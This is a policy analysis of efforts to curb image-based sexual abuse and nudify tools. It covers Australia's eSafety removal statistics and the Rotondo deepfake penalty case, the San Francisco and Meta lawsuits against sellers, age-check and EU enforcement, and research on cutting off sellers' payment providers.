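| 2021–22 | 4,589 | 3,641 | 3,478 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022–23 | 9,765 | 8,415 | 4,547 | 15 | 5 |
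| 2023–24 | 7,570 | 5,785 | 863 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024–25 | 6,279 | 4,636 | 775 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,930 | 2,762 | 574 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32,133 | 25,239 | 10,237 | 22 | 14 |

eSafety sent about 465 informal notifications for every formal removal notice. Eight of the 22 notices went to services, twelve to hosting companies and two to people who had posted images. In the last 18 months of the period it issued only one. Almost everything it achieves therefore depends on platforms agreeing to a request.

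eSafety may issue few orders because platforms agree to its requests, knowing an order could follow. It may also issue few because the sites that refuse a request would ignore an order too. The first explanation is probably true of large platforms and the second of small foreign sites. The figures leave out what happened after each message or notice, so they can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

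eSafety rarely takes formal action against offenders. Apart from the two removal notices and 14 remedial directions, it gave one person a formal warning for posting or threatening to post. Those 17 formal steps against individuals amount to about one for every 1,500 complaints that met the threshold. A small offender in Australia has little more to fear from the regulator than an American one has from a prosecutor.

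### What the 98% removal rate counts

In 2025 eSafety put its success rate in removing image-based abuse at "up to 98 per cent", and in 2026 it was still advertising a 98% rate to victims. But eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* (September 2025) put the share of material removed in the previous financial year at "over 85%". None of these statements defines what eSafety counted.

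The rate presumably refers to the material that eSafety tried to have removed, which may be counted as links, images or cases. It cannot refer to complaints, because in 2024–25 eSafety sent 775 informal notifications, while 4,636 complaints met the threshold. Even if every notification had succeeded and each had dealt with one complaint, eSafety would have secured a removal in at most 17% of those complaints.

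Most complaints about intimate images give eSafety nothing to remove. In sextortion, a blackmailer threatens to send a nude image to the victim's family or friends unless the victim pays. Such threats made up 48.2% of these complaints in 2024–25, according to the *ACMA eSafety annual report 2024–25* (2025). Other threats, and fears that someone might share an image, bring the total to about 56%. A threat to share an image is illegal and so can meet the threshold, but eSafety notes that it cannot remove an image nobody has posted.

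The typical complainant is therefore not a woman who has found a deepfake of herself. According to eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* (2026), the image-based abuse scheme received more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025, 86% of them from males. Men aged 18 to 24 made 42% of the reports. In 2024–25, eSafety put only 52 complaints, or 0.9%, in the category of digitally altered images, though staff may have filed some fakes under other headings, such as images posted online.

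Deepfake complaints are growing, especially from children. eSafety said in 2025 that under-18s had made more than twice as many reports of altered images in 18 months as in the previous seven years. It suspects that schools fail to report many more. For now, its removal rate mostly reflects cases involving real images.

Sextortion also helps explain why eSafety now sends so few notifications. About 580 of the 2024–25 complaints fall into categories in which an image was clearly already online, and the 775 notifications sent that year are roughly what one would expect from that number. The 4,547 notifications sent two years earlier are harder to explain. Notifications fell by 81% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, while complaints over the threshold fell by only 31%. eSafety's figures do not include a reason for the drop in notifications.

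eSafety did not retreat from informal messages in general. In the same year its notifications about the cyberbullying of children rose from 637 to 820, and those about illegal content from 535 to 1,449. The abuse itself is unlikely to have changed so abruptly in one scheme, so a change in practice or counting seems more likely. For example, eSafety may once have reported blackmailers' accounts to platforms and counted each report as a notification. That is a guess, and only eSafety can confirm it.

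If eSafety does get at least 85% of the material it pursues removed, a regulator's request works far better than a victim's. In the audit of X, the platform removed none of the 25 pictures that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. The comparison is loose, since eSafety deals with many platforms and with real victims, but it is the best evidence that a regulator that takes complaints adds something to a platform's own reporting form.

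### A man who ignored the notice

Antonio Rotondo, an Australian who lived in the Philippines, posted 12 deepfakes of six people on a pornographic website between November 2022 and May 2023. All six lived in Australia, and each complained to eSafety or had someone do so for them.

On 5 May 2023, when six of the images were online, eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction about the first two victims. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia, that the notice "means nothing to me" and that eSafety should get an arrest warrant. Two days later he began posting again. By 27 May he had added six more images, some to retaliate against people involved in issuing the notice.

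On 23 May, four days before he posted the last of these images, eSafety sent him two infringement notices, which he never paid. The judge gave the amount as A$3,330 each, but the facts agreed by both sides put it at A$3,300. On 29 May he asked eSafety whether it had the right man and sent a link to his four newest images.

He came to Australia on holiday on 10 October 2023, and eSafety started court proceedings nine days later. On 27 October the Queensland police arrested him over other matters. A week later he began to cooperate, and gave eSafety his consent and login details so that its investigators could delete the images. The first two had been online for almost a year. Longbottom accepted that the images would probably never have come down without this cooperation, which suggests that eSafety had no way to make the website remove them.

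Rotondo admitted every breach, but the civil case still took 23 months. He had no lawyer, so the court appointed an independent one to raise arguments he might miss. Rotondo himself argued that the images were not defamatory and that posting them on a pornography site was less serious than posting them on social media. The judge rejected both arguments because the Act applies whether or not images are defamatory and treats both kinds of site alike.

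The theoretical maximum was enormous, because each day on which he ignored the notice or the direction counted as a new breach.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Penalty imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Posting 12 images | A$1,517,500 | A$303,500 |
| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | A$26,323,500 | A$20,000 |
| Ignoring the remedial direction for 175 days | A$26,323,500 | A$20,000 |
| Total | A$54,164,500 | A$343,500 |

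eSafety had asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000, after discounting its figure for his cooperation and for the overlap between the breaches. The judge charged A$15,000 for each of the first five images, A$18,500 for the sixth and A$35,000 for each one he posted after receiving the notice.

Nobody appears to have reported whether Rotondo has paid any of the A$343,500. It seems unlikely, because he told the court that he had no money or capacity to pay, and he has been in custody since his arrest. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) adds that he had earlier admitted breaking a court order to stop publishing the images and was fined A$25,000 for contempt.

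The police case ended in September 2026. A jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including 11 of stalking and five of distributing intimate images. He had emailed fake nudes of current and former pupils of a Brisbane private school to the school's office. The judge sentenced him to two years, which he had already served while awaiting trial, and he remains in custody on other charges.

### Whom a civil penalty deters

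The penalty raised separate questions of whether it would deter Rotondo and whether it would deter anyone else. Australian courts set civil penalties to secure compliance, and they consider a penalty "oppressive" if it is higher than deterrence requires. The independent lawyer warned that the sum eSafety wanted might be oppressive, depending on Rotondo's means. Rotondo had offered no evidence of his means, and eSafety did not engage with his claim about them, so the judge accepted only that he was not well-resourced.

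If he told the truth, he is judgment-proof, and the size of the penalty makes no difference to him. The A$343,500 is 0.6% of the maximum and is still probably more than anyone will ever collect. He is 56, and if he could pay A$10,000 a year after his release, he would be about 90 when he finished. Custody changed his behaviour, as it did James Strahler's in Ohio.

The penalty makes more sense as a warning to people who could pay it. Under the judgment, defying a notice more than doubles the penalty for each further image. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, gave expert evidence that people may hold back if they know the conduct is unlawful and punishment is likely. In *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* (McGlynn, 2025), she calls the result proof that regulators can challenge the seeming inevitability of this abuse. But punishment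 is far from likely in a scheme with 17 formal steps against individuals in four and a half years.

None of the victims had to give evidence or hire a lawyer. The judge relied on McGlynn and on what one woman had written in her complaint, that she felt "violated, vulnerable and completely without agency". But the victims received no money, because the penalty belongs to the state and a victim who wants compensation must bring her own claim.

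### Deletion services in South Korea and Britain

South Korea's government funds the Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, which opened in 2018. Its staff search for copies of a victim's images, ask sites to delete them and keep checking whether they return, which victims working alone would have to do themselves. By the centre's figures, it helped 10,305 people in 2024 and gave help with deletion about 300,000 times, or about 29 times per person.

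The centre also recorded 1,384 cases of fabricated or edited images in 2024, up from 423 a year earlier. It gives no removal rate comparable to eSafety's, because the 300,000 figure counts help given rather than copies confirmed removed. Korean law lets the state reclaim the cost of deletion from the offender, but that works only if the police find him and he can pay.

In Britain, adults can turn to the Revenge Porn Helpline, which the charity SWGfL runs with government money. It received 22,275 reports in 2024, about a fifth more than the year before. It has no power to order anything, but it reports a removal rate of about 90% and blames much of the remainder on foreign sites that ignore it.

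| | eSafety (Australia) | Support centre (South Korea) | Revenge Porn Helpline (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Independent regulator | State-funded institute | Charity with state funding |
| Can order removal | Yes | No, but larger platforms must act on its requests | No |
| Caseload | 6,279 complaints in 2024–25 | 10,305 people in 2024 | 22,275 reports in 2024 |
| Published removal rate | "Over 85%" and 98% | None comparable | About 90% |

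The British rate is close to the Australian one, although the helpline cannot fine anybody. This suggests that most of the success comes from platforms' willingness to act for a trusted organisation, and that legal powers usually add little. The evidence is weak, since neither body has published how it calculates its rate and their cases may differ. The foreign sites that defeat the helpline also defeated eSafety in the Rotondo case, but eSafety's legal powers did allow it to bring a case when the poster refused.

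South Korea's approach deals best with the repeated searching and reporting that exhausts victims, but it also costs the most labour.

### Cost, reach and speech

A complaint service costs public money for as long as the abuse continues. From 2023–24 the Australian government raised eSafety's base funding to about A$42.5 million a year. In 2024–25 eSafety received about 33,000 complaints across its four schemes, so the funding came to roughly A$1,300 per complaint. That overstates the cost of handling a complaint, because the funding also pays for research, education, industry standards and action against nudify services. Even A$1,300 is a small fraction of the cost of a lawsuit, and much of the benefit goes to blackmailed young men who could not sue an anonymous stranger.

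Enforcing the Act abroad is harder. It covers a man in Manila who posts an image of a woman in Melbourne, but eSafety could do little until he took a holiday in Australia. Getting content removed worldwide is difficult even when a large company hosts it. In 2024 eSafety ordered X to take down a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church, and X hid it only from users in Australia. The Federal Court refused to extend an order requiring X to hide it worldwide, and eSafety dropped the case. British Columbia's tribunal reached a similar result over an intimate image in November 2026. A local block still helps most victims somewhat, because the people whose opinions they worry about, such as parents and employers, mostly live in the same country.

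Critics also object to giving one official discretion over what people may say. This concern is strongest for informal requests to platforms, because they order nothing and so leave the poster no decision to appeal. In early 2025 an Australian tribunal ruled that one such request to X about a user's post was in effect a formal removal notice, so the user could challenge it. That July the tribunal cancelled a formal notice about a Canadian activist's post on a transgender man, because it did not accept that the activist had intended serious harm.

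Both rulings came from eSafety's scheme for abuse of adults, where officials have to judge how offensive a post is and what its writer intended. Only about 4% of the 14,370 complaints in that scheme met the legal threshold, compared with 79% of complaints about intimate images. For an intimate image, officials mainly have to decide whether the person in it consented, which leaves them much less room to favour one opinion over another. An intimate image can still matter to public debate, but such cases must be rare.

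eSafety has since moved some of its work onto a more formal footing. In the adult scheme, informal messages fell from 219 in 2024–25 to five in the second half of 2025. Over the same two periods, notifications under a specific section of the Act rose from 44 to 57. In the image-based abuse scheme it sent its first eight notifications of this kind in late 2025, against 574 informal ones, so most of its requests there still leave no formal decision behind. Publishing a yearly sample of them, with the victims' details removed, would let outsiders check how it uses its discretion.

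Parliament has also discussed the concentration of power in one person. In October 2026, McConvey reported in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* that a committee might replace the single Commissioner. Julie Inman Grant, who has done most of the work of setting up and enforcing the scheme, is leaving the post.

### The digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce the risk of harm before anyone complains. The Act covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social networks (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The government had proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million, but the Greens, whose Senate votes it needed, raised this to 5% of a company's global revenue. Users also gain a right to sue platforms (Stan, *Australia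 passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

Some of the Act is already in force. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports higher penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices, and a new power to have nudify tools removed or blocked. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists audits and a requirement that services have an internal dispute process, which could let both posters and victims contest decisions. The bill examined in the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also dealt with researchers' access to platform data and with "sock puppet" identities. Such rules might make it easier to test removal with invented accounts, as the researchers who audited X did.

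Most objections to the Act are about speech. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and fines of this size would push platforms to censor lawful posts. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. eSafety rejected the warning about free speech, arguing that internet companies make money from engagement and so have a reason to keep posts up (iTnews, *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*).

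That reply is only partly convincing, since a platform earns far less from any one post than it could lose in fines. But the duty applies to a company's systems, as the British removal duty does, so one missed post should not bring a fine. Others think the Act does too little. A commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) described its protections as narrow and unlikely to cover risks such as threats to elections or media freedom, which the EU's law addresses.

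For image-based abuse, the duty may help most with sextortion, which makes up the largest part of eSafety's caseload and which removal notices cannot address. The blackmailer usually has to find the victim through an account on a dating app or social network, and the company can see patterns that a single victim cannot, such as a new account sending the same opening message to hundreds of young men. It could close the account or warn the recipients before anyone sends a picture. eSafety would then receive fewer complaints and have nothing to remove, so neither of its published removal figures would show the improvement.

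## Enforcement against the sellers of nudify tools

Removing images leaves the nudify services running, so a city attorney, a social media company and several regulators have taken action against the businesses that sell the tools.

### The size of the trade

ISD found 181 websites that turn uploaded photos of real people into nude images or videos. Together they received over 40 million unique visitors a month, though this total probably overstates the number of people by counting anyone who visited several sites once for each. The most popular site had 9 million visitors a month, more than a fifth of the total.

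Nobody outside the trade knows exactly what it earns. Indicator studied 85 sites, which together drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, and estimated that they earn about $36 million a year. That is about 16 cents a visit, so most visitors must pay nothing, and about $420,000 a year for the average site. A business of that size can hire a lawyer or pay a modest fine, but it cannot pay the tens of millions of dollars that some of the new laws allow.

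### How sellers advertise and hide

Sellers need strangers to find them, which is easy to do through search engines. 404 Media described research in which three search engines each returned at least one nudify tool in the first 20 results for obvious search terms. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) examined ten sites and found that searches also led to comparison sites that list and promote them.

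Offlimits found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores aimed specifically at making nude images and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully, but disguised apps make that conclusion doubtful. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes an app that both stores listed as an AI companion offering emotional support, while its social media ads offered nude images of real women. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco's City Attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July 2026.

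Sellers also advertise. Indicator (2025) found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. Meta blocks searches for terms such as "nudify", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, but customers can still find the tools through ads.

The owners of nudify tools are much harder to find than the tools themselves. They register companies in places such as Hong Kong and Estonia, and one company may sell the same tool under several names. If a regulator investigates, the owner can sell the site or dissolve the company.

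### Why sellers are still the better target

A survey commissioned by UNICEF suggests that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been targets of deepfake nudes (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). No police force could investigate that many offences one at a time, but a regulator could plausibly investigate 181 nudify websites, or at least the ten largest.

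Evidence is also easier to gather when an authority sues over the service itself. David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible for a victim to determine which website produced an image. The authority doesn't have to trace any particular image, because the service's home page advertises what it does.

A fine may fail to deter sellers even though they are in business for the money. Suppose an owner makes $200,000 a year from a site and keeps only $20,000 in the company. As with an individual who has few assets, a fine above $20,000 would deter the owner no more than a fine of $20,000. An order that permanently closes the site would end the $200,000 annual income. For this reason, closures matter more than the headline penalties in the cases below.

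### The San Francisco lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify sites. His office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) called the lawsuit the first of its kind. The idea came from two of his litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, who had read about girls victimised by such images. Chiu told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after these websites before.

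Chiu sued in the name of the People of the State of California, so no victim had to take part. California's Unfair Competition Law lets some public lawyers sue a business for practices that break other laws, in this case laws on deepfake pornography, image-based abuse and child pornography. He asked for civil penalties and for court orders to take down the sites and stop the owners from opening similar ones.

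At first, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu did not know who owned some of the largest sites. In March 2025 he filed an amended complaint that named more companies and individuals, but *People of the State of California vs. Sol Ecom, Inc* still listed up to five unnamed defendants. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had told Fortune (2024) that Chiu faced "an uphill battle" because so many defendants were outside the United States. She thought the city might still take some sites offline if the owners ignored the suit, since a default judgment could lead to orders affecting registrars, the companies that manage web addresses. Some registrars helped during the investigation, before the city had won any judgment.

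By June 2025, ten of the most-visited nudify sites were offline or inaccessible in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Briver LLC, which the City Attorney accused of running two sites that made nude images of adults and children, had also settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on operating such sites. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the payment equals the maximum for only 40 violations. The ban probably cost Briver far more than the payment, which was about six weeks' revenue if its sites earned what the average site in Indicator's study did.

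By February 2026 the suit covered the operators of 22 tools. Chiu's office had served eight defendants with court papers and settled with two of them. It expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California", as Chiu put it, so some may still have customers elsewhere.

Emily Slifer of Thorn, a child-protection organisation, told Fortune that the case could set a legal precedent. Settlements and default judgments are poor at setting precedent because no judge has to weigh the seller's arguments. According to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025), legal experts expect some sellers to rely on the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. A seller could argue that image-making software is a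 tool of expression. That argument looks weak for one defendant's site, which advertised itself as a way to get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates. It would be stronger for a general image editor that some customers misuse.

### Meta's suit against an advertiser

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, a Hong Kong company behind a network of nudify apps. The complaint alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Indicator reported that Meta accused the company of repeatedly trying to get around its ad review and said the suit aimed to stop the company from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms.

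Even if the case fully succeeded on those terms, the apps would keep running and the women in the images would get nothing. Success would make it harder for a business that relies on advertising to find customers. But Joy Timeline was one seller among many, and within a week Bellingcat had linked more companies to the same network. No judgment in the case appears to have been published.

Ads for nudify tools continued to appear. Between 10 September 2025 and its report later that year, Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator (2026) then counted at least 4,431 more from 4 December onwards, for 13 websites and six apps. One of the apps had over 100,000 downloads from Google's store. Some of the ads seemed to lead to services that never delivered a nude image, which suggests that ordinary scammers had begun running them too.

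These counts are minimums. Meta's figure for one company is more than three times the total Indicator found for all sellers in 2025, although the two may cover different periods. Only Meta could say whether the total number of these ads has fallen since it sued, and how much it has earned from them.

### Age-check law as a substitute

Neither Britain nor Australia had a law banning nudify tools when the first regulators acted, so the regulators used rules meant to keep children away from pornography.

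Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. In May 2025 Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech Ltd, a British-registered company that ran a nudify site. Chiu had already named the company in his amended complaint. It blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began. In November, Ofcom (2025) announced that it had fined Itai Tech £50,000 for not having age checks, an amount that took the block into account, and £5,000 for failing to answer a formal request for information.

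By then Itai Tech had applied to be struck off the register of companies, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. Ofcom can sue for an unpaid fine, and creditors can object to a company's removal, but neither step recovers money if the company has none. Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a site, but this adds little if the site already blocks British visitors. Chiu expected default judgments against three defendants, including Itai Tech. Ofcom and Chiu may therefore both win against the company and collect nothing.

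Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British-based provider withdrew three of the world's most widely used nudify services from Australia in late 2025 after eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, took action. Australian industry codes that came into force in March 2026 require AI services able to produce sexually explicit material to keep out under-18s.

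Two months later, eSafety (2026) issued its first direction under these codes, to a provider in Argentina that had ignored its earlier messages. The provider's service received nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. The provider had 14 days to introduce age checks. If it refused, eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million and order search engines to stop listing the site. The provider withdrew the service and two associated ones from Australia (eSafety, *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*). Visitors now see a blurred page and cannot log in.

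Another provider received a direction in early June and promised to comply within three weeks. According to eSafety, the seven services Australians used most, which had together received hundreds of thousands of visits a month, had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The three that left in 2025 had already returned under a new owner and with age checks, which met the law's requirements but left the services available to adults.

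Age checks prevent only some of the abuse. They can keep a 15-year-old from making a fake nude of a classmate, which matters because so many of the known cases involve schools. But a 40-year-old man can prove his age and make one of a colleague, and the company will have broken no age-check rule. Molly Kelley's acquaintance would also have passed an age check.

Age checks may still put off some adults, because people dislike proving their age to a disreputable website. Pornhub told BBC News in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77% since it introduced them. That figure comes from a company that opposes the rules, and some of the missing visitors will have disguised their location or gone to sites without checks. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for a nudify service.

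Privacy law avoids the age problem because the person in the photo has rights regardless of the customer's age. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned one large nudify service from processing Italian users' data, MLex reported. The authority cited high risks to the people involved, especially minors. Privacy enforcement also depends on a foreign company obeying the order.

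### Britain's supply offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a "nudification tool", whether the customer is a child or an adult. Because an offer is enough, prosecutors should not need to find a customer or a victim. The word "adapt" appears to cover someone who modifies a general image model so that it undresses people.

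An offence that applies to individuals as well as companies also deals with the Itai Tech problem, because a person who supplies a tool would be personally liable even if the company were dissolved. British police could reach some suspects, since Itai Tech was registered in Britain and the provider behind the three services that left Australia was based there. A seller who expects to be prosecuted could still move abroad or sell the business.

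The offence is untested. The government gave no starting date when the Act passed, and The Next Web later reported that Britain planned to have its ban in place by the end of the year. The offence does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026, and if it has not, nobody can yet be charged with it.

### The first day of the EU ban

On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

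The finding comes from an audit that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from Indicator and Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. The auditors ranked the sites by traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb. In October 2026 the ten received more than 38 million visits worldwide, 6.3 million of them from the EU. The auditors checked whether each site opened in the two countries, then uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, so that the test would not abuse a real person.

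| Result of the test | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|
| Refused the picture because of its content | 0 |
| Started undressing it without payment | 8 |
| Showed a nude result for free | 6 |

*Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens (Die Grünen), gives the last figure as five instead of six. It adds that nine of the sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box for the customer to tick. A dishonest customer can tick the box anyway, and the site has no way to know whether the woman in the photo agreed.

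The audit used an artificial picture, which limits what it can prove, and a repeat of the X audit would have the same limit. The ban protects only identifiable people, so a site that undresses an invented person has not necessarily broken the law. A site could refuse photos of real people and accept only synthetic ones, although nothing suggests that any of the ten does. Mantzarlis proposes full access for regulators to how the sites process photos, or a legal safe harbour for tests with real pictures donated by volunteers.

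The audit also found evidence about the models behind the sites, which earlier researchers had been unable to trace. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites chose the label themselves, so it suggests but doesn't prove that they use Qwen.

The first day is far too early to judge whether the ban works. Ofcom took about six months from opening its Itai Tech investigation to issuing a fine, and eSafety's first direction under the codes took about a month to lead to a withdrawal. The European Commission had only just published its draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

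The deadline alone led few sellers to leave or add safeguards, although they had months to do so after the EU adopted the ban in July. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that the one site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. A company inside the EU has more to fear from an EU fine than one outside it, but one site is too few to establish that as the reason.

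Enforcement was also unready. National authorities do most of it, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, which has more than 40 new posts for its tasks under the AI rules (Köver 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Ireland's AI Office was five months old, and Austria had not named an authority, according to the Greens. People can also go to court to enforce the ban, but victims who do so have the usual difficulty finding the owner.

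A better test would be to repeat the audit in summer 2027 and include any new sites that have entered the top ten. Otherwise a site that closed and reopened under another name would count as a success.

### Where the customers go

Traffic figures are a better guide to displacement than a list of closures, but the available figures come from different sources and methods. Murphy (2023) reported the earliest, a count of 24 million visitors in September 2023 by the analytics company Graphika. The 16 sites in the San Francisco suit drew 200 million visitors in the first half of 2024, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*, or about 33 million a month.

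| Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Those Graphika followed | 24 million visitors |
| First half of 2024 | 16 in the San Francisco suit | About 33 million visitors |
| First half of 2025, roughly | 85 in Indicator's study | 18.5 million visitors |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits |
| 2026 | 181 in ISD's study | Over 40 million unique visitors |
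| October 2026 | Ten most-visited sites | Over 38 million visits |

The figures are too inconsistent to show whether traffic fell while San Francisco was closing sites and then recovered, since some count visits and others visitors, and each covers a different set of sites. The two October figures are the closest to a fair comparison because Indicator reported both. By those figures, visits to ten leading sites nearly quadrupled in a year. Some of the rise may come from a different choice of sites, and the Grok scandal in early 2026 may have drawn new customers. The trade might have grown even faster without enforcement, but these figures give no evidence that enforcement has shrunk it.

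One large service may have gained customers from other sellers. Its main address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. Over roughly the same period, visits to Indicator's ten leading sites rose by only 4%, or about 400,000. If the service was one of those ten, as seems likely, it gained about a million visits while the other nine together lost some 600,000. San Francisco announced its ten closures in the middle of this period, so some of the closed sites' customers may have moved to this service. An advertising campaign could produce the same pattern.

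Regulators could measure displacement directly. Let *B* be the fall in visits to the blocked services and *O* the rise in visits to other services that the block caused. The share of the traffic displaced is

*d* = *O* / *B*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a block cuts Australian visits to seven services by 200,000 a month, while Australian visits to other services rise from 300,000 to 380,000. If visits to those other services also grew by 10% in New Zealand, which blocked nothing, about 30,000 of the 80,000 rise would probably have happened anyway. Attributing the other 50,000 to the block gives a *d* of 25% (50,000 of 200,000) and about 150,000 visits prevented a month. Australians who disguise their location would be counted in another country's figures, so the true benefit would be somewhat smaller.

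eSafety has published no such comparison. Its figures cover traffic to the services before it acted, but not where Australians went afterwards.

Some customers will also leave the commercial sites altogether. The research group AI Forensics audited small apps on a large model-sharing site and found that only 3% moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Such apps have no company name or advertising for a regulator to pursue, and many don't state a sexual use. The most active makers on 4chan, who mostly use open-weight models, would be little affected if every nudify site closed. Closures should most affect people who want one picture on impulse and won't spend an evening learning to install a model, probably including many of the schoolboys.

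## Payment firms, hosts, app stores and search engines

A nudify seller can change its name, owner and country, but it still needs a server, a web address, and ways for customers to find and pay it. It buys most of these from large companies with known addresses and reputations to protect. Unlike most sellers, these companies can pay a fine and will respond to a regulator.

One supplier can also serve many sellers. The audit on the first day of the EU ban, Die Grünen's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), found that all ten of the most-visited nudify sites used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack. Eight let customers log in with a Google account, and at least five took payments through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. A year earlier, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025)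 counted five of ten leading sites using Cloudflare and six offering Google login. The two lists may include different sites, so the increase may not be real, but the counts give no sign that suppliers are leaving the trade.

Cutting off a supplier hurts sellers only if they have few alternatives and switching is expensive. The best evidence on both points comes from research on email spam.

### Three banks behind the spam

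*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced how spammers made money. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to see where the links led. They focused on shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programmes, businesses that run the shop and pay spammers a commission on each sale. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to trace the payments.

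When a customer pays by card, their bank sends the money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank lets the seller take cards, and it bears the loss if the seller vanishes and customers demand refunds. Many acquiring banks therefore refuse sellers they consider risky.

The researchers obtained payment details for 76 orders, which went through only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. That figure assumes every shop in a programme used the same bank as the shops the team bought from, which was true in all but two of the cases they could check.

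| What a spammer's shop needed | How concentrated the suppliers were | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar had almost 40% of the addresses | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | One company hosted just over 10% of the servers | From about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks covered over 95% of the goods | Fees, plus days or weeks of checks |

Closing one registrar's accounts would have disrupted a lot of spam, but only briefly, because the spammers could have bought new addresses the same day. Banks were much harder to replace. The team kept ordering for another four months and found that many programmes still used the same bank, while those that had moved used banks already on the list, with one exception.

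Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers. Investigators could keep a list of those acquiring banks current with a modest number of undercover purchases, probably updating it faster than a seller could open a new account. The United States already restricted some card payments for online gambling in a similar way.

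### What happened when the accounts closed

The theory was tested in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers and owners of well-known brands began reporting the accounts of shops that sold counterfeits. A brand owner would buy something from a shop, identify the shop's acquiring bank and complain to the card network, which could fine a bank that did nothing.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They tried to place 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 banks. They obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases an account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

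Accounts also go out of use for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a complaint.

| Next order from the same programme | 185 accounts with no complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced a programme to change banks but seldom put it out of business. Changing banks was still expensive, because providers that serve high-risk sellers commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a seller that loses its account may lose this money. For some programmes, the money held back came to more than $1 million.

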